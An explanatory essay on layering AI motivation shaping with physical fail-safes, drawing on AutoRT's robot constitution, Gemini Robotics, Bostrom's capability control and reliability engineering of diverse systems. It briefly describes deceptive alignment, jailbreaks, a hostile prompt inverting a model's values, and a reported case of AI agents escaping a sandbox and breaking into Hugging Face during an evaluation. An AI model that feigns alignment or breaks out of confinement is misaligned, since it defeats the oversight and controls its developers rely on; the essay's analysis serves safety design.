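# Pairing AI Motivation Shaping with Physical Fail-Safes: The Logic and Limits of Redundancy

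## What are the two layers of protection?

There are two broad ways to keep a powerful AI system from doing harm. In *motivation shaping*, developers try to give the system acceptable goals, mainly through training and written principles. With *physical constraints*, they use hardware to impose limits that the system cannot alter, such as a cut power line or a force limiter on a robot's arm. Both are imperfect, and designers who pair them hope the hardware will hold when the goals turn out to be wrong.

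Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a small version of this pairing into AutoRT, a system that sent one-armed wheeled robots around office buildings to collect training data. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe how the system chose each robot's tasks. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, described the scene in front of the robot's camera. A large language model then proposed tasks, and a language model given a second prompt sorted them into tasks the robot could attempt alone, those that needed a person to operate the arm remotely, and those to reject.

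Both prompts contained a "robot constitution", a list of rules that begins with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first is that a robot may not injure a human being. The researchers dropped Asimov's clause about harm through inaction because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to endanger these robots than the reverse. Other rules barred the robots from tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and from lifting anything heavier than a book.

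The second layer was cruder. Every robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and a physical emergency-stop button could disengage it at once. At least one supervisor kept all the robots in sight unless a barricade closed off the workspace. Staff also cleared unsafe objects from the rooms beforehand.

Ahn and colleagues report about 77,000 trials with 53 robots over seven months; Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives the same number of trials but 52 robots. Despite their number, the trials are limited evidence about AI-driven movement, because a fixed script for picking things up moved the arm in roughly 95% of them and a learned model did so in only 936. The language model chose the tasks, and the safety results are informative about those choices.

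Google DeepMind said it added the extra layers because correct prompts and self-critique "alone cannot guarantee safety". In the researchers' sample of 259 proposed tasks, for example, 31 were unsafe or infeasible. The filtering step caught 17 of those and also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators refused the 14 it missed.

A harsher test used five scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. With neither the constitution nor a filter, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. Adding the constitution to the proposing prompt raised that to 35 of 50. With the constitution in both the proposing and filtering prompts, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were acceptable. The rules helped a great deal, but one in six of the tasks that passed was still unsuitable.

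### Motivation shaping, and why it is hard to check

AutoRT gave the language model its rules only as text in a prompt. Most motivation shaping instead changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

Motivation shaping starts with pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A pretrained model can continue a nurse's notes or a fraudster's email equally well, and developers influence its dispositions at this stage mainly by choosing what goes into the collection. In the next stage, feedback training, people or other models used in their place score or compare the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

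Written principles can guide that feedback. Anthropic's researchers published a method for this, Constitutional AI, in 2022, and it inspired AutoRT's rules. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices become the feedback for another round of training.

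Google DeepMind's later robot models have moved in this direction. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes additional training on safety examples and reports better safety scores when the model also works from a constitution. Performance fell when a hostile prompt told the model to swap its ideas of desirable and undesirable, but the extra training and the constitution made up some of the loss. People no longer have to write the rules themselves. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to generate them automatically and then amend them, which tends to make them more general. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained models to reason explicitly about the safety limits of a particular robot body.

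Developers measure the success of all this work with tests. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks draw on real injury reports, including one about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and check whether a model recognises the danger. These tests are useful, but they show only how a model behaves in the situations their designers included. Even models with high scores can fail. EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) that the model Gemini 4 Argon had 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get round a model's rules. If that figure counts attempts, about one in 200 succeeded, and an attacker can try more than 200 times.

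A deeper problem, which better tests may not solve, is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. One model might refuse to hand a child a knife because training gave it something like concern for the child, and another because refusals earned high scores. Testing cannot distinguish the two, but they may behave differently when no score is at stake. Reading the weights does not yet reveal which goal a model has, since they contain no legible list of goals.

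A system is *misaligned* if its goals or dispositions differ from those its developers intended. Misalignment can be a simple training error whose symptoms a careful tester would find. A worse case is *deceptive alignment*, in which the system has other goals but appears to share its developers' goals in order to avoid correction. Because of these risks, developers also try to train for *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Corrigibility would make every other mistake easier to fix, but it also comes from training, so it is just as hard to verify as the system's other goals and dispositions.

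### Physical constraints and software constraints

A physical constraint does not depend on the answer to any of those questions. A friction clutch slips at the same force whether the motor receives a good instruction or a bad one.

Many physical constraints are *fail-safes*, devices that bring a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, including when the device itself loses power or signal. In an industrial emergency stop, for example, current flows through the button's closed contacts while the machine runs. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit and stops the machine. Similarly, the brakes on most amusement rides are held open by power, so they clamp shut when it fails.

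The *safe state* is the condition in which the system can do no further serious harm. Identifying it takes some thought, because an arm bolted to a bench is generally safe with its motors off, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone.

Every fail-safe also needs a *trigger*, which is the sensor, program or person that activates it. The trigger for AutoRT's stop button was a supervisor, who had to notice trouble while watching three to five roaming robots or up to eight stationary ones. A dead man's switch reduces that burden by stopping the machine as soon as the operator lets go.

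*Software constraints* are easy to confuse with physical ones because people use similar words for both, such as "boxing" or "containing" an AI. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an AI system can use. It consists of code, so the system can get out through a flaw or a careless setting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sandboxes stop many ordinary accidents, and developers are right to use them, but the same skills that make an AI system good at writing code make it good at finding faults in code.

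One test separates the two kinds of limit: would the limit still hold if every program the AI can reach were hostile?

| Limit | What enforces it | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in a robot constitution | A language model with the rule in its prompt | No |
| A boundary on where a robot may drive | Coordinates in the navigation software | No |
| A sandbox | Operating-system or virtual-machine code | No |
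| A force threshold on a joint | A sensor and a controller program | Only if the AI has no path to the controller |
| A stop button in the motor's supply line | A switch contact | Yes, once somebody presses it |
| A barricade round the workspace | The barrier itself | Yes, up to the force the robot can exert |

AutoRT's force threshold is hard to classify as physical or software. Google DeepMind described the robots as "programmed" to stop, so a program stood between the sensor and the motor. The limit is as good as a physical one if that program runs on a separate board that the AI cannot write to or reconfigure. If the AI can send the board an update, the limit is a software constraint. The same question arises in a data centre, where the equivalent of the stop button would be a device that cuts electrical power or network links.

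### What Google DeepMind's later robots kept

Google DeepMind kept the layered design after AutoRT. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), which introduced models that adapt the general-purpose Gemini models to control machines, describes an approach running from low-level motor control up to an understanding of what an action means. Developers can connect the reasoning model to the classic controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a mobile robot balanced. The company's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends such controllers, matched to the particular hardware, for a version of the model that runs on the robot itself.

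*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists "triggering low-level physical safety sub-systems" when needed among its safety measures. Less conspicuously, the reasoning model had taken on a larger part in this by July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes an approach that still combines traditional physical measures with AI safety work, and reports that the model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

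This probably improves protection against everyday accidents, since a model that recognises people in a video feed can react before any joint meets resistance. It is much less useful as a second layer, because the AI decides when to apply and release the brake, so a fault in the AI also makes the brake unreliable.

Google DeepMind does not present the stop-for-people behaviour in Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a substitute for certified equipment, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the behaviour "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the July release, forbid safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. On 10 November, Parada (2026) introduced a newer model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describing it as the company's most capable for controlling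 robots, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety.

### Redundancy, diversity and Swiss cheese

The terms for such arrangements come from engineering and were in use long before they were applied to AI. *Redundancy* means having more than one means of preventing the same harm. Two identical stop buttons are redundant, but if they share a cable, one cut can disable both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes two or more layers fail. The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means building the layers on different principles so that they do not share faults. Training and a circuit breaker work on very different principles, which is much of the appeal of pairing them. *Defence in depth* means using several successive layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

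In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in complex organisations, gave defence in depth its best-known image, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the layer's weaknesses. Some are momentary slips by operators, and others are flaws that designers or managers introduced years earlier. The holes open, close and move about, and a hazard becomes an accident when holes in every slice line up. Google DeepMind, which comments that "No single slice is a perfect barrier," uses the same picture for its robots, with semantic, physical and operational slices.

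We can count how often both layers fail together. A *demand* is an occasion on which a protective layer is needed, and the *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the layer fails on a randomly chosen demand. Each of AutoRT's 31 unsuitable tasks was a demand on its filter. The filter failed on 14 of them, or 45%. Those 14 tasks then became demands on the human operators, who caught them all.

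That perfect record is partly due to where the failures occurred. All 14 came from tasks meant for remote operation, where the prompt asked for complex and creative movements and a person was about to take the controls anyway. The filter was therefore weakest where the next layer was strongest. If a robot working alone had been given the same tasks, the remaining protection would have been a force threshold and a supervisor who was also watching several other robots. The threshold might not have helped, since a gripper can carry a knife across a room without straining a joint. The safety a second layer adds depends on how it performs in the cases the first layer misses, which its average record may not reflect.

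### Bostrom's distinction

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an AI far more capable than people into *capability control*, which limits what it can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it wants to do.

Bostrom's motivation selection is close to motivation shaping. It includes writing rules directly, with Asimov's laws as a cautionary example, and trying to give a system only modest ambitions. His capability control is much broader than physical constraint. It covers physical and informational confinement, limits on a system's intelligence or knowledge, incentives to cooperate, and tripwires that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity. A sandbox and a severed power cable both count as capability control, but the hardware test separates them.

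Bostrom considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure, because unless people intend to keep a superintelligent system locked up forever, they will eventually have to get its motivations right. He therefore recommended using limits on capability to supplement work on motivation and warned against using them to replace it. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an earlier paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, similarly concluded that an AI confined to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

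## How much does a second layer reduce the risk?

Adding limits on capability to motivation shaping, as Bostrom recommended, should make harm less likely, and multiplying the two layers' failure rates gives a first estimate of how much less likely. If one layer fails on a fraction p of demands, the other fails on a fraction q, and the two fail independently, then both fail on a fraction pq. Two independent layers that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million.

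This product rule would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that testers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands. A one-in-a-million claim takes a thousand times as many, about 4.6 million. If the product rule held, testers could support that claim by seeing each of two layers handle about 4,600 demands without a failure.

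Multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the layers are independent, meaning that learning one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Building the layers separately doesn't guarantee independence. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it at the extremely high reliability expected of life-critical software.

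### Difficulty functions

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. From the late 1970s, some advocated N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the programs would still tend to fail together even if the teams never communicated, because some demands are harder than others. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the chance that a layer built in a given way fails on a particular demand x. For a program, it is the proportion of all the programs teams might have written that would fail on x. For motivation shaping, it would be the chance that a system trained in a given way behaves unacceptably on occasion x.

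Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, equally common condition it lands tails 60% of the time. Overall each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule gives 25% for two tails. The correct figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because the same condition acts on both coins even though neither influences the other.

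Protective layers work the same way. On a particular demand x, the chance that both fail is θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), assuming that neither layer interferes with the other. Averaging this over all demands, with common demands counting for more, gives

chance that both fail = p × q + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p is the average of the first layer's difficulty function and q is the average of the second's, so the product rule gives p × q. The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions, which is the average over all demands of (first layer's difficulty − p) × (second layer's difficulty − q). It is positive when the demands that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

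Eckhardt and Lee considered layers built by the same method, which therefore have the same difficulty function. The covariance is then the variance of that function, which cannot be negative and is zero only if every demand is equally hard. They thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to layers built by different methods, with different difficulty functions. This version gives the general formula above. For methods that are equally good on average, the worst case is a shared difficulty function.

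The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose every pump of this type fails in one environment in ten, because it is so harsh, and none fails in the other nine. A single pump and the pair then both fail on 10% of demands, so the second pump doesn't reduce the risk. If each pump instead had an independent 10% chance of failing in every environment, the pair would fail on only 1% of demands.

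### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of occasions are ordinary and each layer fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and each layer fails on half of those. Within each kind of occasion, the layers fail independently.

| Kind of occasion | Share of all occasions | One given layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
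| All together | 100% | about 0.6% | about 0.25% |

A single layer fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599 of occasions, or about 0.6%. Under the product rule, both layers would fail together on 0.00599² of occasions, or about 0.0036%. The true rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or about 0.25%. This is about 70 times the product rule's figure and only 2.4 times lower than the failure rate of one layer.

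Almost all joint failures happen on the hard occasions, so improving reliability there reduces the risk most. Halving one layer's failure rate on hard occasions would halve the joint failure rate. If engineers instead made both layers ten times more reliable on ordinary occasions, the pair would still fail on 0.25% of all occasions. That improvement would probably look better in a test report, though, because nearly all the tests would involve ordinary occasions.

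Littlewood, Popov and Strigini work through a small example with five kinds of demand and four possible programs. One program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. If the two programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of demands.

### When diversity does better than independence

Covariance can also be negative, which happens when the occasions that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other. If the illustrative figures above stay the same but the second layer's hard occasions are a different 1% from the first layer's, each layer still fails on about 0.6% of occasions. But whenever one layer has a 50% chance of failing, the other has only a 0.1% chance, so both fail on about 0.0011% of occasions. This is less than a third of the product rule's figure and less than 1/500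 of the failure rate of one layer alone.

So choosing layers with different weaknesses could help a lot, but it is hard to show that anyone has succeeded in doing so. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. In data from two experiments, Littlewood and Miller found one positive and one negative correlation, and the negative one came from a rather contrived comparison.

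Zero covariance is a more modest goal. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) points out that two layers fail independently if just one of them is equally likely to fail on every demand. For example, a relay might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking on each operation, whatever the AI is doing. If the relay were the whole second layer, the product rule would hold, however erratic the AI. In practice the layer also includes a trigger, such as a sensor or supervisor, which is likely to fail more often in some situations than in others.

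Bishop and colleagues also worked out what engineers can conclude when they know one layer's difficulty function but not the other's. They studied a nuclear reactor protection system with two channels, only one of which contained software. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed on each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall average for the software. The cautious approach is to assume that the software's failures occur on the types of demand where the hardware is most likely to fail.

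Suppose the software fails on 0.1% of all demands. The hardware channel fails 2% of the time on one type of demand, which makes up 1% of the total, and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is therefore 0.02%, and the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.00002%. In the worst case, however, all the software's failures occur on that one type of demand. The hardware's 2% failure rate then applies instead of its average, so the joint rate is 0.1% × 2% = 0.002%, a hundred times higher.

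Motivation shaping is like the software in this example, since developers can estimate its average failure rate from tests but don't know where the remaining failures lie. It would therefore be prudent to judge a physical constraint by the kind of demand it handles worst.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each program so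 that the screening would not remove shared faults.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures.

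Some of the shared faults were easy mistakes to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In later work, Knight and Leveson found that programs could also fail together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. They attributed this to the faulty paths computing related functions on the same inputs.

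The result embarrassed advocates of N-version programming and led to a long argument. The result's leading critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

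Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published about four years after the original paper. They noted that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics' main counterexample had tested independence, because it counted faults in the code rather than joint failures on the same input. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but a separate experiment supports it. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected independence (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, 1991).

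The critics were right that the original experiment had limits. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that diversity was useless.

In Knight and Leveson's data, redundancy helped a great deal. The closest comparison to two protective layers is a pair of programs in which one correct answer is enough. The published counts imply that, averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on about 13 cases in a million. A single program failed on about 700, so adding a second cut failures by a factor of more than 50. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. Majority voting among three programs also helped. Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared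 with 0.07% for one program. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%.

These are averages, and a particular system can be much worse. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) write in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that there is ample evidence that diversity can work on average, but very little about how much it helps. Their way around this problem relies on a second layer simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

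The money for a second layer might be better spent on improving the first. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, describe a long-running disagreement in which opponents of diversity say that better engineering of a single program would do as much, and supporters reply that nobody has shown this. Their model gives a lower limit on the average benefit when teams work separately. If no particular mistake has more than a 10% chance of surviving into a finished program, a second program reduces the average failure rate at least tenfold. A second program therefore helps least with mistakes that almost every team makes.

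Cost used to be the main practical obstacle, because writing a second program roughly doubled the work. Language models have changed that, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification. But programs written by the same model, or by models with similar training, may well go wrong on the same inputs.

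### The beta factor

Engineers seldom know the difficulty functions of the equipment they assess, so many use a simpler approach, the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fixed share, β, of each layer's failures have a common cause that also disables the other layer, and that the remaining failures are independent.

If two layers each fail once in a thousand demands and β is 10%, common causes disable both layers on 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of demands. Each layer also fails separately on 0.0009 of demands, so the chance of two separate failures coinciding is 0.0009², or less than one in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million that the product rule gives. The second layer therefore makes the system about ten times safer, not the thousand times safer it would be if the layers failed independently.

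When failures are rare, a second layer reduces the risk by a factor of roughly 1/β. Littlewood cites a 1981 study for the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority that had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. A second similar layer would make a system about 14 times safer at the low end of that range and 2.5 times safer at the high end. The same study considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands. Allowing for common causes lowered that limit to about five.

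The model assumes that β stays the same as the layers improve, so that making each layer ten times more reliable also makes common-cause failures ten times rarer. Littlewood doubted this, because shared faults may be different in kind from the faults that ordinary testing removes. If so, improving the individual layers will raise β and barely reduce the joint failure rate. This happens in the worked example, where a tenfold improvement on ordinary occasions left the pair no safer. A β estimated from pairs of similar pumps or valves is also a poor guide to a pair consisting of a trained model and a circuit breaker.

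### The chance that the second layer fails once the first has

All these calculations estimate r, the chance that the second layer fails given that the first has failed. If the first layer fails on a fraction p of demands, both layers fail on a fraction p × r, whether or not their failures are independent. If the failures are independent, r equals q, the second layer's average failure rate. Otherwise, r = q + c/p, where c is the covariance between the two layers' failures.

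The difference between q and r can be huge. In the worked example, q is 0.6% and r is 42%, because about five in six of the first layer's failures happen on hard occasions, where the second layer fails half the time. Knight and Leveson's tables contain an even more extreme case. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323, though it failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. If the Virginia program had been the backup instead, about two-thirds of the Irvine program's failures would have done no harm.

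When motivation shaping is paired with physical constraints, r is the chance that the hardware fails to prevent harm when the AI is already acting on bad motivations. Routine hardware tests mostly measure q. An engineer who presses the stop button on a well-behaved robot and sees the motor cut out learns that the switch works, but learns much less about whether anyone would press it in time if the robot were doing something harmful that looked like normal work.

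Developers can estimate r only from cases where the first layer fails. AutoRT had only 14, and although its operators caught them all, a second layer with a one-in-five chance of failing each time would do the same about 4% of the time. To be 99% confident that r is below 1%, developers would need to see the second layer succeed in about 460 such cases in a row. The better the AI's training, the longer they would have to wait for those cases to arise naturally. They could create failures on purpose, for instance by training a model to misbehave and testing the hardware against it, but the resulting estimate of r would be reliable only to the extent that the staged failures resembled real ones.

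## Why pair a complex layer with a very simple one?

Engineers learn slowly how well a second layer works if they have to wait for the first to fail. They can instead make the second layer so simple that it probably contains no design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England pairs a complex layer with a simple one in this way. The difficulty of assessing the two layers in the early 1990s led to a theorem that is also relevant to pairing a trained AI with a crude physical limit.

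The Sizewell reactor has two protection systems. Either can shut it down alone, so the protection fails only if both miss the same demand for a shutdown. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software and also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't rely on software. Littlewood and Rushby write that it might have been simple enough for engineers to claim that it had no design faults.

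The secondary system's simplicity limited the faults it could cover. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, describes a primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary one that covers only the "less unlikely" ones. The reactor would therefore have only one layer of protection against the rarest faults.

That made the software's quality more important. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the software's operation until the station's operator had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. Regulators still accept this kind of pairing. In its assessment of a later reactor design, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation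 concluded that a hardware-based secondary system made the layers of protection adequately diverse.

### Possible perfection

The complex layer, A, fails on a fraction pA of demands. The simple layer, B, is *perfect* if its design will never allow the harm, however many demands it faces, and pB is the probability that B is not perfect. Only failures that affect safety count, so a perfect shutdown circuit can still have a faulty indicator lamp. It can also wear out. Littlewood and Rushby leave such random hardware failures out of their model for simplicity, and engineers have to add them back.

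A particular circuit either has a flaw or doesn't, so the probability that it is flawed needs explaining. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains such probabilities using two imaginary urns. One holds every design that similar teams might have produced for the job using the same methods, and pB is the chance of drawing a flawed one. The other holds every demand the system might face, and pA is the chance of drawing one on which A fails.

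There are four possibilities on any demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | No harm | No harm |
| A fails | No harm | Harm is possible |

Harm is possible only if A fails and B is imperfect. Even then B might work, because a flawed circuit can handle many demands correctly. Littlewood and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that the system fails is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect, or

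P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB

The next step is the crucial one. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere in its design does not change the probability that A fails on this particular demand, just as a draw from one urn does not affect a draw from the other. The first factor is therefore simply pA, and

chance that the system fails ≤ pA × pB

This product needs no covariance term, unlike the one that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined, because pB is the probability that B's design has a flaw, not a failure rate. Any such flaw is present on easy and hard demands alike. The pessimistic assumption also covers the case where the flaw makes B fail on exactly the demands where A fails.

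Dividing the bound by pA shows that r, the chance that the second layer fails once the first has, is at most pB. If pB is 1%, B stops at least 99% of A's failures on average. But this is an average over the designs that might have been built. There is a 99% chance that B stops every failure and a 1% chance that it has a flaw and may stop none.

The main advantage is that engineers can estimate pB by studying B, without waiting for A to fail. They can write down exactly what B must do, prove mathematically that the design does it, and test the result. If B fails even one test, they can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby cite earlier work by Rushby suggesting that values of pB from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible.

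### Faults that reach both layers

Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and evidence about one can affect an assessor's opinion of the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood what the system had to do, and the same misunderstanding could have spoiled B. Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared faults like this are the only good reason for linking the two estimates. They therefore set aside a separate probability, C, that such a fault exists. If it does, they assume that A and B both fail on every demand. The bound becomes

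chance that the system fails ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA is the assessor's probability that A fails on a demand, and PB is the assessor's probability that B is imperfect, both assuming that no common fault exists.

The table gives two cases. Littlewood and Rushby chose the numbers in the first as plausible for a well-engineered system of this kind. The second only illustrates a case where assessors know much less about A and about what the layers share.

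| Case | C | PA | PB | Bound | Part due to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-engineered system | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 0.00002 | half |
| Poorly understood system | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.051 | 98% |

In the second case, making B ten times less likely to be flawed would lower the bound only from 0.051 to 0.0501, while reducing C to 0.01 would lower it to 0.011. Improving the switch would therefore achieve little until the faults that affect both layers had been dealt with.

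Improving the layers does not automatically reduce C, the probability of a common-cause failure, because C, unlike β in the beta-factor model, is not a share of either layer's failures. Britain's nuclear safety principles recommend never claiming a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000. If the layers' failure probabilities, A and B, both reached 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but adding C at that limit would keep the bound on both failing just above 1 in 100,000.

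The definition of C is also deliberately pessimistic. A value of 0.05 means a one-in-twenty chance that the whole arrangement is useless. If the common fault defeated both layers on only 1% of demands, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate instead of 5.

Common faults can come from a system's requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators instead traced the failures to the requirements themselves, and sometimes to the hazard analysis behind them. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not accounted for the failure of a single sensor. A second layer built to the same requirements might have had the same gap.

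### When nobody can show that the simple layer is perfect

Testing alone cannot establish that B is perfect. A circuit that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass a million tests, just as a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues report that if an assessor starts with only a few limited beliefs about B and interprets them as cautiously as possible, even an endless run of successes might not raise the assessor's confidence that B is perfect.

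They therefore propose *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure rate below some very small number ε. Engineers choose ε so that B would probably behave like a perfect system for its whole life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years will face 100 in total, so an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that it will never fail. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound is

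chance that the system fails ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term does not include pA, because B's few failures might all occur on demands where A fails too. The choice of ε therefore matters. If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, an ε of 1 in 10 million raises the bound by only about 1%, but an ε of 1 in 10,000 makes it about 11 times larger. A standard strict enough for a reactor's lifetime may be too loose to show the full benefit of the pair. Still, the concept of quasi-perfection suits physical equipment, since a relay that very occasionally sticks can be quasi-perfect but not perfect.

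Zhao and colleagues also show how much a small doubt can matter. In one example, ε is 1 in 10 million, and an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. If both beliefs are right, the system fails on no more than about 1 in 5 million demands. But the remaining 5% of doubt could include a case where A always fails and B is certainly flawed, so the most cautious estimate of the system's failure probability is 5%. If the assessor can also rule out any pA above 1 in 1,000 and any pB above 1 in 10, that estimate falls by a factor of nearly 10,000, to about 5 in a million.

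### Spurious trips

When either layer can shut a system down, adding a layer also adds a source of unnecessary shutdowns, which engineers call *spurious trips*. A layer can fail to act only when a shutdown is needed, perhaps once a year or once a decade, but it can cause a spurious trip at any time.

For example, a monitor that checks an AI system every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly triggers a shutdown, the monitor will cause about 32 false shutdowns a year. If the AI attempts something seriously harmful once in ten years, there will be more than 300 false shutdowns for every real emergency.

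Littlewood and Rushby's requirements for monitors reflect this difference. They think a monitor can reduce the risk significantly even if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a flaw that makes it miss real problems. They suggest that the chance of a flaw that causes false alarms may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Engineers can relax that second figure if false alarms do little harm, or if testing shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise one.

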